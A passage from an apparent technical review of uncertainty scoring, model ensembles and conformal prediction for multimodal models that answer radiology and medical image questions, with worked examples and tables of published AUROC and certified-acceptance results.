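The second term is the model's average doubt about its answers, weighted by $\alpha$. If the ten answers in the example had only three possible wordings, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average doubt would be $(7\times0.3+2\times0.8+1\times0.9)/10=0.46$. This is also the chance that two new samples would differ. Different wordings of one answer raise this term but add little to the volume.

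Lau and colleagues tested UMPIRE on LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model from 2023. Its average AUROC over five image datasets was 0.804, compared with 0.792 for EigenScore, which measures the spread of the vectors without using the probabilities, and 0.773 for semantic entropy. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, UMPIRE scored 0.800, EigenScore 0.792 and semantic entropy 0.758. After sampling, UMPIRE took less than a thousandth of a second per question, while semantic entropy took about 9 seconds. Five samples gave most of the benefit.

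FUSE adds an estimate of how ambiguous the input is. Zhang and Carlone train an adapter that turns the encoder's fixed vectors for the image and the question into probability distributions. The width of these distributions gives a first estimate of uncertainty, $m_0$. The spread of 50 sampled answers, measured much as in UMPIRE, gives a second estimate, $\hat u$. Bayes' rule combines them into

$$m=\frac{w_0m_0+w_1\hat u}{w_0+w_1},$$

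where each weight is the inverse of that estimate's variance. An input estimate of 0.4 with weight 1 and an answer estimate of 0.8 with weight 3 give 0.7. The final score adds a small margin for the remaining uncertainty.

The table shows AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-13B on everyday questions (VQAv2), questions that need outside knowledge (OKVQA) and questions that people wrote to mislead models (AdVQA).

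| Score | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.757 |
| UMPIRE | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| FUSE, input estimate only | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 |
| FUSE, answer estimate only | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| FUSE | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |

FUSE beat UMPIRE by 0.011 to 0.023. The input estimate's ranking was much worse than chance, which is puzzling. Reversing the ranking would give 0.770 on OKVQA, slightly better than the complete method, so it is unclear what the input estimate contributes or whether it measures ambiguity. Zhang and Carlone call the input estimate aleatoric and the spread of answers epistemic, but an ambiguous film can also increase that spread.

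### SCoOP

Yu, Jalaian and Bastian (2026), in *SCoOP*, combine several models on multiple-choice questions. Each model answers repeatedly, and the share of samples for each option gives a distribution $p_k$ with entropy $H_k$. Models with lower entropy receive more weight:

$$w_k=\frac{1/H_k}{\sum_j 1/H_j},\qquad p_{\text{agg}}=\sum_k w_kp_k.$$

The option with the highest combined probability becomes the answer, and the entropy of $p_{\text{agg}}$ is the uncertainty score. Suppose one model answers "Yes" in nine of ten samples and another in four of ten. The entropies of the two models' answers are 0.33 and 0.67, so their weights are 0.67 and 0.33, and "Yes" has a combined probability of 0.74, compared with 0.65 under a plain average.

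On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, Yu and colleagues tested groups of three models with 72 to 78 billion parameters. SCoOP detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.789 for the average single model. Two simpler ways of combining the models did worse than that average. Taking the answer and score of the least uncertain model gave 0.732, and a majority vote gave 0.757. The vote may score low because three voters can only split in three ways (all agree, two against one, or all differ), which leaves many tied scores.

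When every model in the group was less than 50% accurate, SCoOP's AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.67. SCoOP also gives more weight to models that answer consistently, right or wrong, and a model's weight approaches 1 as its entropy approaches zero. A model as confidently wrong as Qwen2.5-VL was about pneumothorax could therefore outweigh a more accurate but less certain one.

### When sampling is worth the cost

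Seifi and colleagues tested training-free methods on 12 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using five sets of general image questions. The table gives the average AUROC by answer length. The model runs include the one that produces the answer.

| Score | Model runs | Short | One sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
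| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 6 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| VL-Uncertainty, 10 altered inputs | 11 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| KLE, 10 samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Repeated sampling clearly outperforms token entropy on long answers, where no single token determines whether the answer is right. On short answers, it adds almost nothing to token entropy from one extra run. Ten samples of a multiple-choice answer typically fall into one or two groups, which leaves little variation for semantic entropy to measure. The pneumothorax check is a short-answer task, so ten samples are unlikely to be worth running.

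Even on long answers, sampling loses its advantage with models of 26 to 72 billion parameters, where P(True) had an AUROC of 0.76 and the sampling-based KLE had 0.72. P(True) also did much better overall than in the tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, where it stayed below 0.60. The two groups used different questions, so a hospital would need to test P(True) on its own questions.

Temperature made the largest difference. The models produced their answers at a temperature of 0.1, which puts nearly all the probability on one token and leaves little entropy to measure. A separate run at a temperature of 1 raised the AUROC on short answers from 0.62 to 0.75. Graded similarity also helped, mainly on free-form answers. Doubling the number of samples added 0.02 to 0.04 to semantic entropy, and altering the images and questions gave no consistent gain over plain sampling.

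A hospital using any of these scores would have many cases left to review. At an error limit of 20%, far looser than the 5% in earlier examples, KLE could accept 51% of short answers, compared with 78% for a perfect ranking.

### The ultrasound study

A hospital without access to a model's token probabilities can still repeat a question or ask the model to state its confidence. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching website. Each of four commercial models answered every case 20 times.

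The consistency score in the table is the share of the 20 answers that match the most common option. The hybrid score multiplies each option's share by its average stated confidence and takes the highest product. If a model chooses option A 14 times with an average confidence of 80 and option B 6 times with an average of 90, the products are 56 and 27, so the hybrid score is 56.

| Model | First stated confidence | Consistency | Hybrid |
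|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

The hybrid score had the highest AUROC for three of the models. For Claude, the confidence stated with the first answer had a higher AUROC than any score computed from all 20 answers. The sample is too small to settle the order. Gemini's 95% intervals, for example, overlap for the hybrid score (0.731 to 0.920) and the consistency score (0.682 to 0.897). The AUROCs are also based on slightly different answers, because the stated confidence refers to the first answer and the consistency score to the most common one.

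The benefit of repeated sampling depends on the model. For Gemini, it turned a nearly useless score into a good one. For GPT-5, 19 extra queries raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.767. Repetition barely improved accuracy, except that Claude's rose from 49% to 55% when the researchers used its most common answer.

### When models are wrong together

All these methods assume that agreement is a sign of correctness. Suppose three models each get 20% of yes/no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of the questions, and all three are right on 51.2%. A hospital that accepted only unanimous answers would therefore accept answers to 52% of the questions, and 0.8/52, or 1.5%, of those answers would be wrong.

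Now suppose half of each model's errors have a shared cause, such as a type of film missing from everyone's training data. The shared cause makes all three wrong on 10% of the questions. On the other 90%, each model is wrong one time in nine, independently of the others, which keeps its total error rate at 20%. All three are now wrong on about 10.1% of the questions ($0.1+0.9\times(1/9)^3$) and right on 63.2%. Unanimous answers are wrong 13.8% of the time, well above a 5% limit. The models also agree on 73% of the questions instead of 52%, so the ensemble would look more reliable.

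Repeated samples from a single model are even more exposed, because they all come from the same network. Lau and colleagues state that UMPIRE cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently with high probability, because both of UMPIRE's terms are then low.

Multimodal models' errors overlap. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models from eight families on three sets of image questions and estimated that together they were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained models with different visual encoders ignored the image and confidently gave the same wrong answer. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

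Other evidence seems more favourable. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, errors were strongly correlated between models with the same architecture but only weakly between different architectures. Even weak correlation adds up in a large group, however. If every pair of models has an error correlation of $\rho$, averaging $K$ votes reduces random error as much as

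$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent votes would. With a correlation of 0.3, 17 models are worth 2.9 independent ones, and no number of additional models could raise this above 3.3.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which mostly covers text models, found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In one of its tests, a Llama model with vision and a related text-only model gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

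*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how voting can fail when models make the same mistakes. When text models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer. These were legal questions without images, so the figures may not apply to radiographs.

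### The case for ensembles

Disagreement between models is useful even when their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. If two models answer "Yes" and "No" to the same question about the same film, one of them must be wrong, and the hospital can defer the case without knowing which. A second model can expose an error that the first would repeat in every sample.

In Kale and Bajwa's results, Qwen2.5-VL answered "No" to every pneumothorax question, so sampling it again would probably have revealed little. Pairing it with Lingshu would have produced a disagreement on 67% of the films with a pneumothorax and about 14% of the healthy ones, but both models would have answered "No" on the remaining 33% of the pneumothoraces. The two models would have disagreed only when Lingshu answered "Yes", so the hospital would have done just as well with Lingshu alone.

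An ensemble therefore needs models that are individually competent and make different mistakes. If five versions of Qwen outvote three models from other developers, a simple majority may count the same mistake five times. Bugaud let each model family agree on an answer first, then gave each family one vote. This raised accuracy by 18 to 26 percentage points on questions where the majority had been wrong and the best model right. Across all questions, Bugaud's best method, a trained classifier that also considered each model's quality, raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points.

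Instead of assuming that errors are independent, a hospital can run the ensemble on labelled films and count how often unanimous answers are wrong, separately for "Yes" and "No". If unanimous "No" answers are wrong too often, adding another model from the same family is unlikely to help much, and the hospital needs a model with different weaknesses or a person to read those films.

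## Conformal prediction and certified error limits

A hospital that counts errors on labelled films can only estimate a system's error rate, and a lucky sample can make an unsafe system look safe. Split conformal prediction and Learn-then-Test use labelled cases to provide guarantees. Split conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Learn-then-Test looks for a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a limit. Both methods work with any model and any confidence score, provided that future cases resemble the labelled ones.

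### Building a prediction set

Suppose a hospital asks a model for the main finding on a chest film and offers four options: pneumothorax, fluid around the lung, pneumonia and no abnormality. It has a calibration set of 199 films with answers from experts, and it wants 90% coverage, meaning a 90% probability that the prediction set contains the correct option. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, describe the procedure for text questions, and it is the same for images:

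1. For each of the 199 films, the software looks up the probability $f(x)_y$ that the model gave to the correct option $y$ and computes a score, $s=1-f(x)_y$. A high score means that the model considered the correct answer unlikely.
2. The software sorts the $n$ scores and takes the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate. Here $200\times0.9=180$, so the threshold $\hat q$ is the 180th smallest score.
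3. For a new film, the prediction set contains every option whose score is at most $\hat q$:

$$C(x)=\{y: 1-f(x)_y\le\hat q\}.$$

If the 180th smallest score is 0.85, every option with a probability of at least 0.15 enters the set.

| Film | Pneumothorax | Fluid | Pneumonia | No abnormality | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Pneumothorax |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.40 | Pneumothorax, no abnormality |
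| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | All four options |

Kumar and colleagues compare such a set to a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that a doctor still considers plausible. The set for film 2 leaves a radiologist with two possibilities to distinguish, but the set for film 3 rules nothing out.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 199 calibration films and the new film could trade places without changing their joint probability. Random draws from one population meet this condition. The new film's score for its correct option is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in a ranking of all 200 scores, if there are no ties. The prediction set contains the correct option exactly when the new score is among the lowest 180, so

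$$P(y\in C(x))=\frac{180}{200}=0.90.$$

In general, the probability is $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil/(n+1)$, which lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise it. The formula uses $n+1$ because the new film is ranked along with the $n$ calibration cases. With fewer than 9 calibration cases, the required cutoff is beyond the largest available score, so the prediction set must include every option to guarantee 90% coverage. Avoiding this at 99% coverage requires at least 99 cases.

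This argument doesn't require an accurate model or calibrated probabilities, but a poor model produces large sets. In Kale and Bajwa's test, half the films showed a pneumothorax and Qwen2.5-VL answered "No" every time. To reach 90% coverage across all the films, the sets would have to include "Yes" for at least 80% of those with a pneumothorax. The model gave "No" a higher probability on those films, so the sets would include "No" as well. The hospital would receive "Yes or No" for at least 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax, which would meet the guarantee but would not help with diagnosis.

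### An average over patients

The 90% is an average over cases, and the probability for a particular patient can be much lower. Suppose 80% of films are easy and their sets contain the correct option 99% of the time. The other 20% show small pneumothoraces, and their sets contain the correct option 54% of the time. Overall coverage is $0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.54=0.90$, which meets the guarantee, but the sets for patients with small pneumothoraces miss the correct option 46% of the time.

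The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. Once the hospital has chosen its 199 films, the long-run coverage is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%. For about 95% of random calibration sets of this size, coverage lies between roughly 86% and 94%. A larger calibration set narrows this range.

No method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without further assumptions, as Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) note in *Sample then Identify*. A hospital can get closer to that guarantee by calibrating separately for groups it can identify in advance, such as emergency and routine films. The ranking argument then applies within each group, but each group needs its own labelled cases. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new one.

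Even average coverage can fall below its target if the new cases come from a different population. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated a text model on computer science questions and tested it on business ethics, coverage was about 83% instead of the target 90%. Weighted and adaptive versions of conformal prediction are designed to correct for such changes.

### Set sizes in 18 models

Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, compared the prediction sets of 18 multimodal models on six multiple-choice datasets. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, with a coverage target of 90%. They could read the answer-letter probabilities for 16 of the models. The table gives the accuracy and average set size, with the score $1-f(x)_y$, for five of these models on school science (ScienceQA, up to 5 options), medical images (WorldMedQAV, up to 6)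 and difficult university-level questions (MMMU-Pro, up to 10).

| Model | ScienceQA | WorldMedQAV | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 90.4%, 1.0 | 49.9%, 3.5 | 30.6%, 6.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.4%, 1.3 | 63.1%, 2.8 | 34.0%, 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 79.0%, 1.6 | 63.8%, 3.8 | 25.6%, 7.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.5%, 1.8 | 58.2%, 3.1 | 26.0%, 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0%, 1.9 | 40.6%, 4.1 | 18.7%, 8.6 |

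Measured coverage reached 90% in most tests and fell slightly short in some. The prediction sets were small only where the models were already accurate. On the medical questions, even the most accurate model left nearly four options open on average, so a doctor would still have to choose among them.

The choice of score also affects set size. An alternative method, Adaptive Prediction Sets, scores each option by adding its probability to those of all more likely options. For film 2, "no abnormality" would score $0.50+0.40=0.90$. Averaged over the six collections, this method gave larger sets than $1-f(x)_y$ for all 16 models. InternVL3-8B, for example, averaged 4.2 options per set with Adaptive Prediction Sets and 3.2 with the simpler score.

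Azad and colleagues conclude that larger models "know better what they don't know". Their evidence is weaker than it appears, because a more accurate model gets smaller prediction sets even if its confidence is no better at identifying its errors. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were almost equally accurate on the medical questions, yet Qwen's sets contained one more option on average. The trend also has exceptions. On MMMU, an easier version of MMMU-Pro, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen was 12 percentage points more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter one, but its sets were slightly larger when averaged over the three scores in the study.

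Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 do not provide token probabilities, so Azad and colleagues asked the models to write a likelihood for each option. They tested this substitute on GPT-4o mini, where its rank correlation with the actual token probabilities averaged 0.41 but was only 0.06 on MMMU-Pro. Conformal prediction accepts any score, so noisy likelihoods would enlarge the prediction sets without breaking the formal guarantee, although Azad and colleagues warn that the substitute lacks this guarantee. The published set sizes for Claude and GPT-4o mini are identical on all six datasets, which is a more serious problem and probably a mistake in the table.

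### Sampled answer sets for free text

A free-text question has no fixed list of options from which to build a prediction set. TRON, the method in *Sample then Identify*, makes its own list by sampling answers, and it uses conformal calibration twice.

1. For each calibration question, the software samples answers until one is acceptable and records how many it needed. It sorts these numbers and takes the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. If this is 12, the model will answer every new question 12 times, and the probability that none of the 12 is acceptable is at most $\alpha$.
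2. The software groups answers with the same meaning and computes each group's share of the samples. For each calibration question, the score is 1 minus the share of the acceptable answer. A second miss rate, $\beta$, sets the threshold for this score in the usual way.
3. For a new question, the prediction set contains every answer whose share is large enough.

Suppose the threshold requires a share of at least 0.10. Of 12 answers about a film, 7 mean "right-sided pneumothorax", 3 mean "normal lungs", 1 means "fluid" and 1 means "rib fracture". A single answer has a share of only 0.08, so the set contains pneumothorax and normal lungs. The probability that the set has no acceptable answer is at most

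$$1-(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)=\alpha+\beta-\alpha\beta,$$

which is 19% when both miss rates are 10%.

Wang and colleagues tested TRON with eight models on four collections of questions about videos. The miss rates stayed within the limits, even when they used only a tenth of the data for calibration. At the 19% limit, GPT-4o mini's sets contained 1.1 to 1.4 different answers on average, and those of VideoLLaMA-7B, an older open model, contained 1.6 to 2.8. The guarantee applies only to the average miss rate. When the researchers sorted Gemini 1.5 Pro's sets on one collection by size, the miss rate for one size reached 20.65%. A score that also gave credit for similar answers lowered the highest miss rate on that collection to 16.67%.

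TRON assumes that the model will produce an acceptable answer to every calibration question if it is sampled enough times. This assumption fails if the model always answers "No" when asked whether a film with a pneumothorax shows one. Li, Hu and colleagues drop the assumption for text models in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026). They fix the number of samples and count the calibration questions for which no sample is acceptable. If there are 30 such questions out of 199, the lowest miss rate the hospital can request is about 30/200, or 15%, because no rule for choosing among the samples can recover an acceptable answer when none was sampled.

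### Removing unsupported claims

Prediction sets don't suit radiology reports, because a doctor wants one report, not a set of alternatives. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents ConfLVLM, which removes claims until the rest meet an error limit. A language model first splits the text into claims. The software then scores how well the image supports each claim, removes those that score at or below a threshold and combines the rest.

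Suppose a calibration report has five claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the claims at 0.6 and 0.3 are false. The lowest threshold that removes both false claims is 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.5. The software finds this threshold for every calibration report, and with 199 reports and a 90% target, it uses the 180th smallest threshold. By the same ranking argument as before, a new report filtered at that threshold has at least a 90% probability of containing no false claims. A hospital can also allow some error by assigning a penalty to each kind of mistake and limiting the total penalty.

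Li and colleagues tested ConfLVLM on descriptions of 500 everyday photographs. They split the photographs at random 50 times, each time using 400 for calibration and 100 for testing. GPT-4o judged which claims were wrong. LLaVA-1.5 made at least one error in 87.8% of its descriptions. The abstract reports that ConfLVLM reduced this to 10.0% by catching 95.3% of the wrong claims, although it describes the 87.8% as a rate per claim. Reaching the same level with GPT-4o mini required removing far fewer claims. The quality of the score used to filter claims affects how much true text remains. For LLaVA-1.5, filtering with scores from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image, removed fewer claims than filtering with the model's own token probabilities. *IntroConformal* (2026) aims for the same kind of guarantee using signals from inside the model.

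The guarantee covers only the claims left in the report. Li and colleagues count an empty response as free of error, so ConfLVLM can meet any error limit by deleting every claim. If a model wrongly writes "no pneumothorax", the filter may remove the sentence, leaving a report that doesn't mention the pneumothorax. A doctor could easily take that omission as a normal finding. A hospital that used this method would need to mark where the software had removed a claim and have someone check those findings.

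### Coverage is not an error limit

A simple rule for automation is to accept the answer when the prediction set contains one option and defer when it contains several. Some robot planners use this rule, but 90% coverage does not limit errors among the accepted answers to 10%.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 films get a set with a single option, and 60 of those options are wrong. Another 40 misses occur among the 700 larger sets. The sets miss the correct option on 100 of the 1,000 films, so coverage is exactly 90%, but 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. Coverage alone gives only a loose limit, because all the misses could fall among the single-option sets:

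$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{single option})\le\frac{\alpha}{P(\text{single option})}=\frac{0.10}{0.30}\approx33\%.$$

In Kumar and colleagues' text experiments, prediction sets with a single option were correct close to 90% of the time for most subjects. That is encouraging, but the coverage guarantee doesn't ensure this accuracy.

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other losses, but the loss must never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. The error rate among accepted answers can increase. Score C, from the earlier example of 100 answers, ranked three wrong answers at the top and all 80 correct ones next. Raising its threshold until only those three wrong answers remain increases the error rate from 3.6% to 100%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) replaces the ratio with a difference. It requires the expected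 number of accepted errors, minus the error limit times the expected number of accepted answers, to be at most zero.

### Learn-then-Test and the number of labels

*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a method that also works for losses that rise and fall. It treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. The software starts from the assumption that the error rate among accepted answers is above the limit $\varepsilon$, and certifies the threshold only if the calibration results would be very unlikely under that assumption. If the threshold accepts $m$ calibration answers and $k$ of them are wrong, it passes when

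$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\varepsilon^j(1-\varepsilon)^{m-j}\le\delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly $\varepsilon$. With $\delta=0.05$, the hospital has 95% confidence that a certified threshold keeps future errors within the limit, as long as future cases are like the calibration cases.

If the hospital has fixed one threshold in advance and sees no errors in $m$ accepted cases, the condition becomes $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le0.05$. A 5% limit then requires at least 59 accepted cases ($\ln0.05/\ln0.95=58.4$), and a 1% limit requires at least 299.

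| Error limit | One preset threshold, no errors | One preset threshold, one error | 100 thresholds, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 757 |

The last column is higher because every additional threshold is another chance to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, so with 100 thresholds, each must pass at 0.0005. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies this correction to a list of thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. It notes that searching the data without the correction accepts more answers but gives no guarantee.

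These numbers count only accepted cases. If the threshold accepts 30% of films, the hospital needs about 197 labelled films to obtain 59 accepted ones, and nearly 1,000 to obtain 299. Limiting the share of pneumothoraces that the system misses takes even more labelled films. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses at most 5% of them, the hospital needs at least 59 films with a pneumothorax, and the system must clear none of these. If 5% of the hospital's patients have the condition, it must label about 1,180 films to find 59.

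A safe system can also fail the test. A system with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of making no errors in 59 accepted cases. With 181 accepted cases, the test allows up to four errors, and the same system passes about 70% of the time. Score B, which had one error among its 60 accepted answers, would fail at a 5% limit because passing with one error requires at least 93 accepted cases.

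### What 1,000 local labels can certify

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured how much medical work such a certificate would release from review. It tested nine confidence scores on five general-purpose open models: InternVL3.5-14B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-27B, DeepSeek-VL2 and LLaVA-NeXT-13B. The questions came from SLAKE (2,094 questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans), GMAI-MMBench (21,748 multiple-choice questions from many specialties) and PATH-VQA (6,111 questions about pathology images). Average accuracy was 60.9% on SLAKE, 47.2% on GMAI-MMBench and 39.5% on PATH-VQA.

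The researchers split each collection into a calibration half and a test half, and GPT-5 mini graded the answers. They tested 100 thresholds at 95% confidence. For the pooled results, they used one threshold for all five models.

The table shows how the nine scores performed before any medical training. "Certified" means the share of test answers that the system could accept at a 20% error limit. The four trained probes (SAPLMA, InternalInspector, CCPS and BICR) had learned only from everyday images. CCPS measures how a model's internal states respond to small disturbances. Prompt Ensemble averages confidence over the original question and ten paraphrases.

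| Score | SLAKE AUROC | SLAKE ECE | SLAKE certified | GMAI-MMBench certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-likelihood | 0.659 | – | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| Mean token entropy | 0.658 | – | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| P(True) | 0.646 | 0.240 | 9.9% | 0 |
| Self-Probing | 0.632 | 0.301 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt Ensemble | 0.634 | 0.150 | 3.6% | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 0.628 | 0.129 | 0 | 0 |
| InternalInspector | 0.681 | 0.031 | 7.6% | 0 |
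| CCPS | 0.543 | 0.177 | 0 | 0 |
| BICR | 0.695 | 0.203 | 6.0% | 2.1% |

No score could certify any answers on PATH-VQA. On SLAKE, the two simple token scores certified the most answers, although InternalInspector had the best calibration and BICR had the best ranking. This can happen because certification depends on how few errors there are among the most confident answers.

A hospital with labelled questions can use all of them to set the threshold, or use some to retrain the probe on its own kind of question and the rest to set the threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared the two approaches with 1,000 SLAKE questions, averaging over five random draws and leaving the multimodal models unchanged. BICR's pooled certified acceptance rate was 6.8% when they used all 1,000 questions to set the threshold, and 37.6% when they used half to retrain the probe. InternalInspector's rate rose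 from 7.7% to 18.4%.

Part of BICR's gain probably came from putting the five models' scores on the same scale, which changes how one model's answers rank against another's. Applying Platt scaling to each model's scores, without retraining the probe, gave 15.0%.

The gains were smaller on the other collections, even with 2,500 labels. BICR rose from 0.4% to 9.3% on GMAI-MMBench and from 0% to 11.4% on PATH-VQA. With 250 labels or fewer, no pooled threshold passed on any collection.

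### Results for each model

A hospital would normally deploy one model, so figures pooled across models can be misleading. This table shows the certified acceptance rate for BICR at a 20% error limit, first with all labels used to set the threshold and then with half used for retraining. The rates are based on 1,000 labels for SLAKE and 2,500 for the other datasets.

| Model | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
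|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 30.5%, 70.0% | 4.0%, 10.8% | 0, 16.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.1%, 64.9% | 4.8%, 19.8% | 0, 28.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 38.2%, 52.3% | 0.5%, 2.5% | 0, 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 4.4%, 12.4% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

After retraining, 52 to 70% of the SLAKE answers from the three most accurate models could be accepted, but none from the least accurate model could. Some of the smaller figures are averages that include at least one draw that certified nothing, so a hospital could use up its labels and still not have a usable threshold.

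Labels are sometimes more useful for setting the threshold than for retraining the score. Using all 500 SLAKE questions to set the threshold gave Qwen3-VL-8B a certified acceptance rate of 48.7%, compared with 5.1% when half were used for retraining. The original score was already good, and the remaining 250 questions were too few to certify the new one. With 1,000 questions, Gemma-3-27B with InternalInspector also had a higher rate when all were used for the threshold (49.6%) than when some were used for retraining (35.8%).

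Skipping certification risks exceeding the error limit. For comparison, the researchers also chose the most permissive threshold that kept calibration errors within 20%, with no margin for chance. Thresholds chosen this way exceeded 20% error on the test half in 409 of 778 cases. Certified thresholds did so in 1 of 210 cases, where the error rate was 20.3%. A fixed threshold of 0.8, which needs no labels, exceeded the limit in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers, and in the worst case 72.3% of the accepted answers were wrong.

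### Answers, questions and images

Labelled cases can be counted individually only if they are independent. Suppose a hospital finds no errors in 59 accepted answers, but the answers concern only 12 images. If answers about the same image tend to be right or wrong together, the hospital may have as little as 12 cases' worth of evidence. Twelve cases without an error can rule out only error rates above 22%, whereas 59 independent cases could rule out rates above 5%.

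Each SLAKE question had five answers in the pooled test, one from each model. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated every answer as independent, the original BICR probe appeared to certify 26.9% of answers. This fell to 6.0% when they treated each question as one case. Excessive caution doesn't fully explain the drop, because the threshold based on independent answers exceeded the 20% error limit on the test half. Its error rate, averaged over questions, was 20.9%, compared with 9.1% for the threshold based on questions.

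SLAKE's 2,094 questions also share only 180 images. The researchers divided the collection by question, so every test image also appeared in the calibration half. The 37.6% therefore applies to new questions about familiar images. A hospital needs a guarantee for new patients, which requires counting each image as one case. Counted this way, the original probe certified nothing and the retrained probe certified 30.6%, still in all five draws. If a hospital takes several films of each patient, it should count each patient as one case instead.

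### What the retrained probe learned

A retrained probe may learn which questions are easy instead of which images the model has read correctly. To check this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier on the same questions without the images, the answers or the models' internal states. On SLAKE, this classifier predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.695 for the original BICR probe and 0.835 for the retrained one. The classifier certified 13.3% of answers, or 29.2% when combined with the original BICR score, while the retrained probe certified 37.6%. Much of the improvement in ranking could therefore have come from the wording of the question alone, and wording cannot help a hospital that asks the same question about every image.

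The models did use the images, since 60.9% of the previously correct answers became wrong when the researchers replaced each image with a black one. But on GMAI-MMBench, neither the original nor the retrained probes were less confident about answers that stayed the same when unrelated photographs replaced the medical image. Only P(True) was less confident about these answers, by 1.4 percentage points. A certificate can still be valid, because it limits the average error rate whatever the score relies on.

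### Stricter limits

A 20% error limit is far too loose for clearing patients with a suspected pneumothorax. At a 10% limit, no pooled threshold passed, whether all the labels were used to set the threshold or were split evenly. Some single models did better on SLAKE. InternVL3.5-14B reached 26.9% on average after retraining, though not in every draw, and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 21.6% with the threshold alone. At a 5% limit, none of the 462 combinations of model, score, collection and number of labels passed.

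Some of this failure comes from the models' low accuracy (31 to 72%), and a more accurate model could do better. The test did not include medical models such as MedGemma. The grading also makes strict limits harder to meet, because the grader, GPT-5 mini, erred mostly by rejecting answers that a human annotator accepted. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite a similar difficulty in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, where keeping errors below 5% on questions about whether an object was present meant withholding more than 80% of the claims.

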